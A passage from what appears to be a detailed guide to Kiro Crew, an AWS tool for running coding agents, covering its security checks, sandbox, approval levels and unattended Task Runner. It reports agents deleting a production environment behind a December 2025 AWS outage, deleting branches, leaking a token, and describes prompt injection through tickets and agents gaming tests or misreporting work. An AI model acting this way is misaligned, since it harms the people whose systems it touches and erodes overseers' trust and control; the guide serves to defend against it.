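| `kirocrew: command not found` | The terminal isn't searching the folder that holds the program | Add `~/.local/bin` or `~/.kiro/crew-venv/bin` to the PATH and reopen the terminal |
| `AcpTimeoutError` | The agent is missing, signed out or still starting | Wait a minute on the first launch, then check the sign-in |
| "Agent execution disabled" | Docker or Linux is blocking the sandbox | Allow the sandbox to start, as described below |
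| The Gateway won't start | Another program may be using port 5476 | Run `kirocrew gateway --port auto` |
| The dashboard shows error 403 | The login token has expired, or the user's IP address has changed | Run `kirocrew token --ttl 2h` for a new link |
| Memory search finds only matching words | The search model hasn't finished downloading | Wait a few minutes, then check the network and disk space |

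If Kiro Crew detects that it can't start its sandbox, it blocks the agent's commands. The fault is easy to misread because the dashboard and chat bots keep working. On Ubuntu 23.10 and later, this can happen when the user opens the AppImage version of the desktop app directly, and running `sudo kirocrew sandbox install-profile` fixes it. In Docker, the user can either change the container's security profile so that the sandbox can start, or let agents run without the sandbox, which leaves the container as the only barrier around them.

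If an `AcpTimeoutError` continues after the first launch, the cause is often a faulty MCP configuration, which `kirocrew setup --agent-only --clean` rebuilds. If the agent starts but crashes repeatedly, the machine may be short of memory, and running fewer subagents can help.

Error messages in the dashboard include a button that passes the problem to the agent. If the agent itself has failed, `kirocrew doctor --bundle` collects the diagnostic files in a zip archive, removes sensitive details and prints a link for reporting the fault on GitHub.

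## Limiting what the agents can do

Kiro Crew's agents run commands with whatever access the user's computer and logins give them, often while nobody is watching. One risk is that the model runs a destructive command by mistake. Kiro warns in the documentation for its command-line agent that an agent asked to "clean up old files" might delete important configuration files, and that one asked to optimise cloud servers might shut down servers in use. Anthropic, which keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, reports that agents have deleted remote git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and have tried to run migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a production database.

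Agents can also leak secrets such as passwords and access keys. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. An agent could make the same mistake in a public pull request.

Hidden instructions are harder to guard against. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same prompt, and it can mistake the page's text for the user's request. Somebody could write a ticket that tells any agent reading it to post the project's keys in a comment. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the security of GitHub's automated agents, also warns of a related risk, that an agent with internet access might rely on documentation from a "sketchy website".

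According to Kiro's *Permissions*, a cloned repository may contain agent profiles and standing instructions that change how the agent behaves. Kiro's editor and interactive command-line sessions therefore treat a project as untrusted until the user accepts it. Kiro stores the user's decision outside the repository so the project's own files can't change it.

### The AWS outage involving Kiro

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two AWS outages. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system in mid-December 2025. They said engineers had let the Kiro coding agent make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

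Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a named set of permissions, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Decoder places that region in mainland China. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

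Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event did happen, but elsewhere within Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that the agent deleted the environment, and the newspaper's original story included Amazon's defence that this was "user error, not AI error". The agent chose to delete the environment, and the role allowed it to do so. Amazon addressed both problems by requiring peer review for access to production systems.

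Amazon's staff began using Kiro Crew at least several weeks after the outage, so the agent was not running under it. The case is still relevant because Kiro Crew also runs Kiro's agents and can't detect whether a role gives them more access than its owner intended. Anyone setting it up should limit the accounts' access first and treat the program's own checks as a backup.

### The eight checks in order

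Kiro's *Security*, as updated on 12 October 2026, lists eight checks and the order in which they apply.

| Check | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owner lock | Messages from people the owner hasn't approved | Instructions hidden in a page or ticket that the owner asks the agent to read |
| 2. Denied commands | Known destructive commands and common ways of exposing credentials | A harmful command that isn't on the list |
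| 3. Policy ceiling | Actions outside the limits in the policy files | A mistake within those limits |
| 4. Sensitive paths | Direct reading of protected files, such as those in `.ssh` | Exposure of a password that somebody left in an ordinary file |
| 5. Tool approval | An action that a person rejects | An action that a person approves without reading it |
| 6. Input validation | Malformed or overlong input to a tool | A well-formed request to do the wrong thing |
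| 7. Operating-system sandbox | Programs started by the agent from opening hidden credential folders | Bad edits to files that the agent is allowed to change |
| 8. Output redaction | Recognisable keys and tokens from appearing in a chat | Exposure of a secret in an unfamiliar format |

The owner lock on Slack allows a single owner, while Discord and Telegram use lists of approved user IDs. On WhatsApp, the owner can admit other people to a group conversation, but when the agents are Kiro's own, those people get separate sessions without any tools. Kiro Crew logs the messages it ignores.

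None of the eight checks is designed to recognise a hidden instruction. If the owner asks the agent to read a ticket, the request passes the owner lock, no matter who wrote the ticket. If the agent then does what the ticket says, the other checks can only limit the damage. Blocking access to a stored key, for example, is useful whether the agent tries to read the key on its own or because of an instruction from a stranger.

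Most of the protection for secrets doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Kiro's *First-Class Windows and Linux, a Secrets Vault, and a Code-Editing Dashboard* describes the encrypted vault introduced in version 0.4.0. The configuration file for an outside tool can contain a reference such as `secret://NAME`, and Kiro Crew looks up the value when it starts the tool. If the vault has no secret of that name, the tool doesn't start. The dashboard shows the names of secrets but never their values. Kiro Crew also removes sensitive environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) from the agents' processes.

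The redaction filter checks outgoing replies for AWS keys, GitHub and Slack tokens, database addresses and more than 15 other patterns. It runs before Kiro Crew shortens a long text, so it doesn't miss a key that would be cut in half. The model has already processed the text by then, so the filter can only keep secrets from the people and services that receive the reply. Kiro removed the scan of terminal output in version 0.3.0 because it garbled emoji and Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, and sometimes hid secrets that users had printed on purpose.

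A web link can also leak data, because the agent can put text in the address. Kiro Crew marks links with suspiciously long or encoded queries and lets the user inspect the full address before opening one. It also refuses to let the agent send a file whose contents look like a credential. The owner can allow that one delivery by approving it in the dashboard and then running a command on the Gateway's computer. The command doesn't work while Computer Use, the feature that lets an agent operate desktop programs, is on, because an agent might otherwise type the approval itself.

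Tools that the owner has pre-approved skip some of the checks, and in some cases the log as well.

### Deny rules block what they list

A deny rule is a pattern that blocks a matching command before Kiro Crew asks anyone to approve it. The program had 137 of them at launch. According to the October documentation, the built-in rules cover commands that:

- delete everything on the disk or in the user's home folder
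- push code directly to a protected branch such as `main`
- shut down servers on Amazon's EC2 service, destroy resources created with AWS's CDK tool, or delete a database table
- print stored keys, or ask a cloud server for its temporary credentials

The rules apply even when the user has approved every tool for a session, so a person can't approve a listed command by clicking too fast. Kiro Crew enforces the rules itself rather than through the agent's configuration, so an agent can't weaken them by editing its own configuration file. It also rechecks an approved action against the current rules just before running it, in case the rules changed while the request was waiting.

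Kiro has had to make the matching more precise because the rules used to catch some ordinary work, such as a text search through all the folders in a worktree, that resembled a risky command. False alarms are a security problem as well as a nuisance because they can lead people to turn rules off. The owner can turn off individual rules, or all of them except those that are pinned.

In the launch announcement, Kiro called this safeguard "denied-by-default commands", which is misleading. "Deny by default" usually means that a system blocks everything except what somebody has allowed, which is how Kiro Crew treats Discord messages. Its command rules instead list what to block, and any other command goes on to the next check. The phrase is accurate only in the sense that the 137 rules are on by default.

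A built-in list can't cover every team's tools. If a company deploys its website with a script called `ship-it.sh`, no general rule will match that name, so the company has to add its own rule. It is unclear whether the rules would have prevented the December outage. One of them blocks `cdk destroy`, but neither Amazon nor GeekWire names the command that deleted the environment.

Kiro's command-line agent has stricter defaults. Without custom rules, it can read the project's files and run a few harmless commands, such as `git status`, but it needs approval for nearly everything else. Under Kiro Crew, the Gateway handles the agent's permission requests, so how restricted the agent remains depends on the approval level.

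### What the sandbox hides

On Linux, the sandbox uses namespaces, which can give a process its own view of the file system, and on macOS it uses Apple's Seatbelt. The sandbox has three modes.

| Mode | Credential folders it hides | What remains visible | Kiro's suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `auto` (the default) | GnuPG, Google Cloud, Azure and Docker | AWS, SSH and Kubernetes folders | Most users |
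| `strict` | All of those, plus AWS, SSH and Kubernetes | In the SSH folder, only the list of known servers | Locked-down installations |
| `off` | None | Everything | People who understand the trade-off |

The default leaves those three folders visible because common tools need them. Git often uses an SSH key to reach a code host, and the AWS command-line tool reads its login from the `.aws` folder. The agent's own file tools can't open these folders, and deny rules block the usual commands for printing their contents. But a program the agent starts can still use the credentials. For many developers, these are the most powerful credentials on the machine, since they give access to servers, cloud accounts and Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's services.

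Under `strict`, the AWS tool can't find a login stored in the usual folder, `kubectl` loses its connection settings for Kubernetes, and git can't use SSH keys kept in files. Anyone whose agents only edit and test code locally may not notice. For git, Kiro offers a workaround that keeps the key files hidden. Many developers already run an SSH agent, a small program that holds their keys and uses them on request. Sandboxed processes can send requests to it, which lets them use a key without being able to copy it. This access is off by default, and the owner allows it by creating a consent file from a terminal outside the sandbox. Kiro warns that any code the coding agent runs could then use every key the SSH agent holds, so it makes sense to load only the key the job needs.

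Kiro describes Kiro Crew's sandbox as isolation of the file system, so it may not control which websites a program can reach. Kiro CLI has a separate sandbox for shell commands, and this one can block their network access or limit it to common development sites. Kiro says this second sandbox doesn't cover the agent, its file tools or remote MCP servers, and "cannot guarantee complete isolation".

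Kiro Crew's default sandbox setting at launch is a little unclear. Kiro called the sandbox "opt-in" in the notes for version 0.1.2, but the sample configuration in the README from the same period set it to `auto`. By October, `auto` was the documented default.

Kiro Crew can't apply the sandbox on some less common Linux processors, such as 32-bit ARM, so it won't start an agent there unless the owner has explicitly accepted running without the sandbox. When Codex is the backend, it won't start if the sandbox is off.

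Windows has no equivalent of the barriers that Kiro Crew uses on Linux and macOS, so at launch agents on Windows ran unconfined or not at all. Version 0.2.0, described in Kiro's *Persistent Browser Mode, Eight New Apps, and Windows Support*, added a configurable level of sandboxing to the Windows desktop app. Version 0.4.0 added a limit on the agents' processes and memory, which can stop a runaway program but doesn't hide any files. By October, Kiro Crew relied on Kiro CLI's internal sandbox on Windows and refused to start the agent if that sandbox was off. Keeping agents away from SSH keys is simpler on Linux or a Mac.

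### Approval levels and Autopilot

A call that passes the deny rules and the policy limits may still need approval. The October documentation describes five levels:

| Level | What Kiro Crew does |
|---|---|
| Automatic (the default) | Runs the tool call without asking |
| Interactive | Asks the user to approve the call |
| Trust this command | Stops asking about one exact command for the rest of the session |
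| Trust this tool | Stops asking about one tool, whatever it does, for the rest of the session |
| Autopilot | Approves every tool for the rest of the session |

Automatic and Autopilot have nearly the same effect. Autopilot is mainly useful to someone who has chosen Interactive and wants to turn off the questions for one session. Kiro advises using Autopilot "sparingly" because it removes the human check on tool calls, which seems inconsistent with a default that removes the same check for everyone. The name can also be confusing because the Kiro editor had its own Autopilot mode, which Kiro has since renamed "Accept file changes".

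Automatic approval may not have been the default at launch. In early August, the sample configuration in Kiro's README set `approval_mode` to `interactive`, and the README listed interactive approvals among the main safeguards. By 12 October, the documentation listed Automatic as the default. The release notes for versions 0.1.2 to 0.5.0 and for 0.13.0 don't mention a change, so AWS may have made it in a version between 0.5.0 and 0.13.0, or without announcing it. The default may also never have changed, since a sample configuration can show a sensible choice rather than the default.

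Kiro Crew uses the current default for any missing setting, so if the default level did change, people who had never chosen one may have lost their approval prompts when they upgraded, without noticing. The current level appears under Settings → Security.

After the outage reports, an AWS spokesperson said that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action", according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The spokesperson was describing Kiro in general, months before Kiro Crew was released, so the statement may not apply to Kiro Crew today. AWS has kept the more cautious default for organisations in the LTS edition released in November, which leaves automatic approval off unless an administrator's rule allows it.

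It is reasonable to argue that agents should ask for permission less often, because a person who approves dozens of harmless commands in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a figure of 97% and suggests that many people click through by reflex. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the percentages don't show how many dangerous ones got through. Anthropic was also using the figures to justify a mode with fewer prompts.

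As documented in October, Kiro Crew's Automatic level runs any command that no rule forbids, without a model first checking whether it is safe. Kiro's editor, command-line agent and web version offer such a check through an option called "Approve for me", in which a model approves actions it rates safe, blocks those it rates unsafe and leaves uncertain cases to the user. Anthropic's auto mode similarly uses a classifier to review actions in the user's place.

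Version 0.5.0 made interactive approval less tedious. Kiro added short summaries of long shell commands, with the full text available on hover, and a button that approves or rejects everything in the queue. The user can also reject one call and let the agent revise it. The summaries should help people notice a bad command. The bulk button probably makes one easier to miss, although the confirmation lists every command it covers.

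Interactive approval can also delay work when nobody is there to respond. A request made at midnight may wait until morning, or it may expire. If it expires, Kiro Crew records a timeout rather than a refusal. In version 0.13.0, Kiro added an optional preview feature that sends pending approvals to the user's chat apps. Long tasks and scheduled jobs have their own approval arrangements.

The same version turned on, by default, a guard against changes that use guessed values. A model can request several tool calls at once, for example to look up a ticket and to change it. If the change includes an ID or value that the agent hasn't yet seen, the model has probably guessed it, and Kiro Crew refuses the change. Users can turn the guard off.

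### Policy files set a ceiling

Approval settings are choices that a user can change from one session to the next. A policy file sets limits that hold across all of them. Kiro Crew reads two kinds of file:

- The policy, `security_policy.json`, sets the outer limits for the whole installation.
- A profile sets narrower limits for one task or one way of using the program, such as a chat service.

An agent can take an action only if both the policy and the profile allow it. Kiro's notation for this is Policy ∩ Profile, where ∩ means the overlap between two sets. If the policy allows an agent to read files, edit files and search the web, and a profile allows it to read files, search the web and send messages, the agent can only read files and search the web. A running agent or App can give up some of these remaining permissions, but it can't add any.

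One documented policy lets an administrator turn off the anonymous usage signals by adding an entry that sets telemetry to disabled. The dashboard then shows the user that its telemetry switch no longer has any effect.

To keep agents from changing their own limits, Kiro Crew makes the policy, the profiles and the list of denied commands read-only for sandboxed processes. Since version 0.13.0, on Linux, it also holds any change it doesn't recognise in its main configuration files until the user applies or discards it. The owner of the computer can still change a local policy, so an organisation may prefer to publish one centrally. Each installation then downloads the policy and keeps using its last copy if the server is unavailable.

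Errors in a policy file generally make Kiro Crew stricter. For example, it rejects a file with a misspelled sandbox setting instead of ignoring the line. Running `kirocrew policy validate` finds such errors, and `kirocrew policy explain` describes how Kiro Crew would treat a particular tool call. Policy files are optional, and without one, only the built-in rules cap what agents can be allowed to do.

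### The signed audit log

Kiro Crew logs tool calls, approvals, refusals and other security events. It signs the log with HMACs, codes that it calculates from the entries and a secret key. If somebody changes an entry, its code no longer matches, so `kirocrew security verify` can detect the change. `kirocrew security events` lists recent events.

Kiro Crew keeps the key on the machine that wrote the log. It leaves the key out of backups and creates a new one after a restore, so one computer can't produce entries that appear to come from another. A valid signature shows that an entry is unaltered, but not that the action was a good idea. The log is most useful after an incident, when people need to know whether the agent deleted something, which command it used and whether anyone approved it.

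### An agent that opens pull requests but can't deploy

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix small bugs in an online shop overnight. The agent should push each fix to a separate branch and open a pull request for it. It must not merge the pull requests or deploy anything to the live shop, which the team updates with AWS's CDK tool.

1. **Limit the accounts.** The developer creates an SSH key that works only for this repository and a token that can open pull requests there. The machine gets no AWS role that can deploy. On the code host, the developer protects `main` so that a merge needs a colleague's approval. These limits hold even if every setting in Kiro Crew is wrong.
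2. **Store the logins.** The token goes in the vault, and the settings for the code host's MCP server refer to it by name. The SSH key goes in an SSH agent that holds no other keys, and the developer creates the consent file that lets sandboxed processes use it.
3. **Turn on the strict sandbox.** The command is `kirocrew config set agent.sandbox strict`. If an AWS login or a Kubernetes configuration is still in its usual folder from earlier work, the agent's programs can't open it.
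4. **Add deny rules.** The built-in rule against pushing to `main` stays on. Under Settings → Security → Denied Commands, the developer adds `cdk deploy` and any deployment script that the team has written.
5. **Choose an approval level.** Interactive is the better choice for the first few runs, while the developer is there to see what the agent tries to do. Automatic is reasonable after that, because the agent has no login that can change the live shop.

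Kiro's own agent can enforce a further set of rules from a file called `permissions.yaml`. Assuming that the MCP server is named `github`, the file might contain:

```yaml
rules:
  - capability: shell
    match: ["cdk deploy*"]
    effect: deny
  - capability: mcp
    match: ["github/merge_pull_request"]
    effect: deny
  - capability: fs_write
    match: [".github/workflows/**"]
    effect: deny
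```

The first rule repeats the ban on deploying, and the second stops the agent from merging its own work. The third protects the files that control what GitHub runs automatically, because a change to them could start a deployment. When one command contains several others, Kiro's agent checks each part separately. Kiro's documentation describes this file for its editor and command-line agent, not for Kiro Crew, so the developer should confirm that the rules work before relying on them.

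The developer can test these limits safely in a test project with no access to the live shop, by asking the agent to run `cdk deploy` and then checking the log for the refusal. A second request, to fix a spelling mistake and open a pull request, should succeed. If it fails, the most likely cause is the strict sandbox, because git can't reach the SSH key until the consent file is in place.

The team should also check what its automated build does with a new branch. Some companies deploy a preview of every pull request, using the build system's credentials rather than the agent's. Kiro Crew would not block that deployment, so the team has to restrict it in the build system.

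## Handing over a long task

The Task Runner, the part of Kiro Crew that carries out specs, is for projects that have a clear end but take too long for a single chat. According to Kiro's *Workflows*, updated on 18 November 2026, one chat turn can last up to four hours. AWS designed the Task Runner to work unattended for ten hours or more.

AWS was more cautious about this kind of work in the Kiro editor, which at first made developers start every task in a spec themselves. The reason, Ding and Swaminathan write in *Run all tasks* (Kiro's *Blog*, January 2026), was that in internal tests the agent sometimes worked well alone but at other times made mistakes that took users too long to trace and fix. Once the editor had better checks, the team added a button for running all the tasks. One of these checks was property-based testing, which generates many inputs and tests whether a rule, such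 as "a deleted user can't log in", holds for all of them. Even then, Ding and Swaminathan recommended the button for smaller features.

A ten-hour migration is a much bigger job, and the Task Runner may have weaker checks than the editor. Kiro lists property-based testing of specs only for the editor, so a developer who wants it in a Task Runner project should ask for it in the spec.

### Writing the spec

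The Task Runner accepts any Markdown file, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. A language model reads the file and turns it into ordered steps with dependencies, acceptance criteria and approval points. The model has to guess anything the file leaves out.

A good acceptance criterion names a command that either passes or fails, so the result doesn't depend on the opinion of the agent that did the work. "The code should be easy to maintain" may still be worth writing down as guidance, but it has no such command, so a person has to judge it at the end.

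Kiro's documentation includes a sample spec for moving a Node.js service to Go. Several lines in it need more detail before a machine can test them properly. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Line in Kiro's sample | Problem | A version that a machine can test |
|---|---|---|
| "The new implementation must handle the same load" | It doesn't give the load | At 500 requests a second for 10 minutes, 95% of replies arrive within 120 milliseconds |
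| "No behavior change observable from the client" | It doesn't explain how to look for a change | The old and new services give the same replies to the same 212 requests |
| "All unit tests pass with `go test ./...`" | The agent writes most of the Go tests | The team's own tests, which the agent may not edit, also pass against the new service |

An agent can satisfy the line about unit tests without producing working code. Go's test command succeeds on a project that has no tests. An agent that misunderstands how password resets work can also put the same mistake in the code and its test, so the test passes. The team's existing tests, which call the service over the network, avoid both problems and work whatever language the service is written in.

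Here is an illustrative spec for the same migration, with invented file names:

```markdown
# Move the user service to Go

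## Goal
Rewrite the Node.js service in `services/user` in Go.
Clients should notice no difference.

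## Requirements
- Put the new code in `services/user-go`.
- Support all 14 endpoints in `docs/user-api.yaml`.
- Do not edit `services/user` or `contract-tests`.
- Do not change the database schema.
- Record design decisions in `services/user-go/DECISIONS.md`.

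## Steps
1. Create the Go project and a health-check endpoint.
   Test: `contract-tests/run.sh health`
2. Move the 9 endpoints that read data. Depends on step 1.
   Test: `contract-tests/run.sh read`
3. Move the 5 endpoints that write data. Depends on step 2.
   Test: `contract-tests/run.sh write`
4. Run the load test and fix what it finds. Depends on step 3.
   Test: `./load-test.sh`
5. Deploy to the staging server. Depends on step 4.
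   force_approval: true

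## Acceptance criteria
- `go test ./...` passes in `services/user-go`.
- `contract-tests/run.sh all` passes all 212 tests.
- `./load-test.sh` reports no errors at 500 requests a second
  for 10 minutes, with 95% of replies within 120 ms.
- `git diff main...HEAD -- services/user contract-tests`
  prints nothing.
```

Steps 1 to 4 each have their own test because the full set of 212 can't pass until step 3 is done. Without separate tests, the agent might waste its attempts at step 2 on endpoints it hasn't reached yet. The last criterion checks whether the agent has changed the old service or the tests, because the requirements forbid such changes but don't prevent them.

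The developer should check the tests before the run starts. They can run the tests against the old service, where all should pass, and then against a server that returns only errors, where all should fail. Any test that passes both times is useless for this job.

A developer who has only a rough idea can click "Refine into Spec" on the dashboard to have a model rewrite it under the headings Goal, Requirements and Acceptance Criteria. The model does this in a single call, without tools or a chance to ask questions. It can't look in the repository to count the endpoints or find the name of the test script, so the developer should check every such detail before clicking Run.

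Users can submit a finished spec through the dashboard's Projects panel, a chat message, Slack or a terminal. At launch, Kiro also offered the Task Runner as an App. The terminal command is `kirocrew run TASK.md`, and adding `--timeout 3600` sets a time limit. The `--no-test` option turns off the tests, leaving only an agent's review to catch mistakes, so it makes little sense for an unattended run.

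### One step, from new session to accepted commit

Suppose the run has reached step 3 of the illustrative spec, the five endpoints that write data. As Kiro described the loop on 25 September 2026, the Task Runner handles the step like this:

1. It opens a new session. The prompt contains the step, the spec, the run's working notes, and the user's stored preferences and lessons. It also contains a list of earlier commits and a summary of the files they changed.
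2. The agent reads the code, writes the endpoints and runs whatever commands it needs. It may start subagents for parts of the work.
3. The Task Runner runs the tests. If they fail, it tries the step again.
4. If the tests pass, it commits the changes to the run's own branch.
5. A separate agent session reviews the diff, the line-by-line record of what changed.
6. If the reviewer accepts the diff, the step passes. Otherwise the Task Runner removes the commit, puts the files back as they were and tries again.

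A step gets up to three attempts. After that, the Task Runner asks the model for a new plan.

Starting each step in a new session keeps old test logs and abandoned ideas out of the prompt. If the conversation within a step reaches 80% of the context limit, Kiro Crew shortens it. However, a new session can miss something an earlier one worked out, because the list of commits has only one line for each and the summary names the changed files without including their contents. For example, if the agent decides in step 2 to store all times in UTC, the agent in step 3 may not find out. That's why the illustrative spec asks for a file of design decisions.

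The reviewer works from the diff and ignores the agent's account of what it did. This should catch an agent that reports adding a permission check when it hasn't. The reviewer also has no earlier reasoning of its own to bias it. But Kiro guarantees only a separate session, which may use the same model, and the same model can misread the same spec twice. A missing change, such as an update to a second file, is also harder to notice in a diff than a bad one.

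Kiro's summary of the loop puts the review before the commit, but its list of git commands puts the commit first. Anyone watching the branch may therefore see a commit that is still waiting for review, and that commit disappears if the reviewer rejects it.

Colleagues shouldn't build on the branch during a run, because the Task Runner removes a rejected commit with `git reset --hard HEAD~1`. GitLab advises against undoing commits this way on a shared branch because the result clashes with other people's copies. A developer can still look at an attempt the reviewer rejected, since `git reflog show` lists recent commits, including removed ones, until git cleans them up.

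### What the worktree isolates

For an existing repository, the Task Runner creates a worktree and a branch named `kirocrew/task/` followed by the run's ID, so it doesn't change the developer's own copy. If the folder has no repository, the Task Runner creates one.

A worktree starts with only the files committed to git, so the agent doesn't see the developer's uncommitted edits. It also lacks files that git ignores, which often include installed packages and local settings. If the first test fails because of a missing package, the spec should include the setup command.

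Anything outside the folder is still shared. Two runs that start a test server on port 8080 will conflict, and two that use the same test database can change each other's data. Giving each run its own port and database avoids both problems.

### Three steps on one branch

Steps that don't depend on each other run in batches of up to three. Kiro gives each run one branch and, if there is a repository, one worktree, but its documentation doesn't explain how three steps share them. If three agents worked in the same folder without any coordination, the git commands that Kiro lists could do damage:

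- `git add -A` collects every change in the folder, so the agent that finishes first could trigger a commit that includes half-finished work from the other two.
- `git diff HEAD~1` compares the folder as it is now with the previous commit, so the reviewer could see edits from all three steps and reject the wrong one.
- `git reset --hard HEAD~1` removes the latest commit, which might belong to another step. It also throws away uncommitted edits to files that git tracks.

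The Task Runner may prevent this, for example by making steps take turns committing or by giving each step its own hidden worktree. Developers can check whether it does in the public source code.

The problem occurs in practice when agents share a folder. *I told a sub agent to check before committing* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a case in which one agent's commit picked up deletions that two other agents had prepared. Nothing was lost, but only because the replacement for the deleted material was already complete. The setup in DZone's *Two AI Coding Agents* avoids this risk by giving each agent its own worktree, all starting from the same commit.

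The Kiro editor also runs independent tasks at the same time. Kiro's *Parallel Task Execution, Quick Plan, and Requirements Analysis* describes running them in "parallel waves", with each task in its own isolated context. This separates the tasks' conversations but doesn't by itself prevent them from changing the same files.

A developer can quickly test the Task Runner by giving it three small independent steps in a test repository, each editing a different file, and checking whether every commit contains only one of the files. A clean result is encouraging but not conclusive, since the steps may have finished at different times. For important work, it is safer to make each step depend on the one before, as the illustrative migration does. This is slower because the steps then run one at a time.

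### The limits on a run

Kiro documented these limits on 25 September 2026, and its notes for version 0.13.0 list no changes to them.

| Limit | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at a step | 3 | To stop the agent from repeating work that keeps failing |
| Recoveries after a process crash | 2 for each step | To allow for crashes without using up the attempts |
| New plans | 2 for each run | To let the model divide the work differently after a step has failed |
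| Steps | 50 for each run, including any that a new plan adds | To stop the plan from growing indefinitely |
| Steps at once | 3 | To avoid starting too many tool processes together |
| Runs at once | 3 | To limit the total load on the computer |
| Time for a test command | 90 minutes | To end tests that hang |
| Time without activity | A warning after 60 minutes, a session reset after 2 hours | To find and restart an agent that has stopped responding |

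Kiro says it limits a run to three steps at once because each step starts about five processes for its outside tools. A full batch therefore starts about 15 processes. Three runs with full batches could start about 45, which would be a lot for a laptop.

The cap of 50 steps includes replacement steps. A plan that begins with 45 steps has room for only five more if something goes wrong, so a very large project is better split into several specs. Slow tests can also add hours to a run. If a step fails all three attempts and its tests take the full 90 minutes each time, testing that step takes four and a half hours.

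Most of the limits appear in the documentation as constants in the program's code. Changing one probably means editing the source.

### Illustrative example: how long twelve steps take

Suppose a spec has twelve independent steps, and each takes 20 minutes. They would take four hours one after another. The Task Runner does them in four batches of three, which takes 4 × 20 = 80 minutes.

Suppose one step takes 60 minutes. The other two in its batch finish after 20, but the next batch can't start until the slow step is done. The run takes 60 + (3 × 20) = 120 minutes, 40 more than before. A program that started a new step whenever one finished could do the same work in 100 minutes if it began the slow step early.

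A retry has the same effect as a slow step. If a 20-minute step fails twice and passes on its third attempt, it takes 60 minutes and delays everything after it. Two such steps add 40 minutes if they are in the same batch and 80 if they are in different ones. Splitting a slow step into smaller ones can help if the pieces don't have to wait for each other.

Running three steps at once can make a project at most three times faster. Kiro says that running tasks in parallel in the Kiro editor can make a spec with four or more independent tasks up to four times faster. Running steps in parallel doesn't speed up a migration in which every step depends on the one before.

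### Illustrative example: how often twelve steps succeed

Suppose every attempt at a step has the same chance of success, *p*, and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. A step fails only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)³. The chance that all twelve steps pass is then:

(1 − (1 − *p*)³)¹²

If each attempt at a step has an 80% chance of success, three attempts in a row fail 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The step therefore passes within three attempts 99.2% of the time, and the chance that all twelve steps pass is 0.992¹², or about 91%.

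| Success per attempt | All twelve pass with one attempt each | All twelve pass with up to three attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 99% |
| 80% | 7% | 91% |
| 65% | 0.6% | 59% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 20% |

On these assumptions, retries turn an agent that would almost never finish into one that usually does. They help much less when each attempt has only a 50% chance of success. The results also depend on how Kiro counts attempts. It refers to "up to 3 attempts" in one place and to three retries in another. If the first attempt doesn't count as a retry, each step gets four attempts, and the chance of finishing the task in the 50% case rises from 20% to 46%.

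Real failures are less independent than this. If the spec is ambiguous, a password is missing or a test is wrong, the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, 80% of steps always succeed and 20% never do. First attempts still succeed 80% of the time on average, but retries never help, so all twelve steps pass only 7% of the time. With the same 80% success rate on first attempts, the chance of passing all twelve steps can therefore be anywhere from 7% to 91%, depending on why attempts fail.

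Review loops in Kiro Web, a related AWS product, used to run for three to five passes and then fail. According to Kiro's release notes, they now pause after two rejected passes by default. This change suggests that repeated attempts often don't help, but AWS may also have wanted to save money or involve the user sooner, and it published no success rates.

According to Kiro, task failures become lessons for later sessions, so a second attempt may be better informed than the first. The two new plans could also let the model replace a step that can't work. But the calculation doesn't account for steps that pass with wrong results.

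### What goes wrong and how it shows

Weak tests are the hardest problem to notice because every step passes, often at the first attempt, and the fault appears only when somebody uses the software. A changed test file or a drop in the number of tests is a warning sign. In the illustrative migration, the developer can check that the final test output shows 212 tests. If it shows 180, the agent may have skipped or removed some.

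The Task Runner issues a warning after two identical errors. After three, it marks the step as failed with the message "Loop detected". Process crashes don't count towards the three. An agent that fails in a slightly different way each time may escape this check, though it still runs out of attempts. When the same error keeps returning, the cause is often outside the agent's control, such as a package missing from the worktree. The developer can fix it and resume the run.

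Each piece of text from the model, each tool approval and each recovery resets the inactivity timer, so an agent that keeps writing counts as active even if it achieves nothing. A test suite that prints nothing for more than an hour may trigger the 60-minute warning even though nothing is wrong. Kiro CLI has a much shorter timer for stalled model replies, which Kiro set to warn after 60 seconds of silence and cancel after 300, so the Task Runner's longer limits are probably most useful for commands that hang.

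A crash in the reviewer is more worrying, because the Task Runner counts a step as passed if the review itself fails with an error. This is a reasonable way to keep a faulty reviewer from blocking a long run, but it means that a step marked "passed" may not have been reviewed. Kiro's list of notifications includes failed steps and new plans but not failed reviews. The developer can look for errors with `kirocrew logs`. A large change that spent almost no time in the reviewing stage, which the dashboard marks with a magnifying glass, may also point to a crash.

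If the Task Runner can't set up a Git repository, it carries on without one, leaving no commit for the reviewer to read or for the Task Runner to undo. It's worth checking soon after the start that the run's branch exists.

The Task Runner sends a notification when it has a plan, when a step passes or fails, and when the run ends. The plan is worth reading closely because its list of steps will often show if the model has misunderstood the spec. Cancelling at that point wastes a few minutes instead of a night. `kirocrew run cancel` followed by a run's ID cancels that run. Without an ID, it cancels every run.

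After the run, the developer can open the spec, the plan and the result of each step in a new chat and ask questions about them. The saved results are short extracts, so the chat may not include a full test log. Passing every step doesn't merge the branch, and a person still has to review the work as a whole.

### After a pause or a restart

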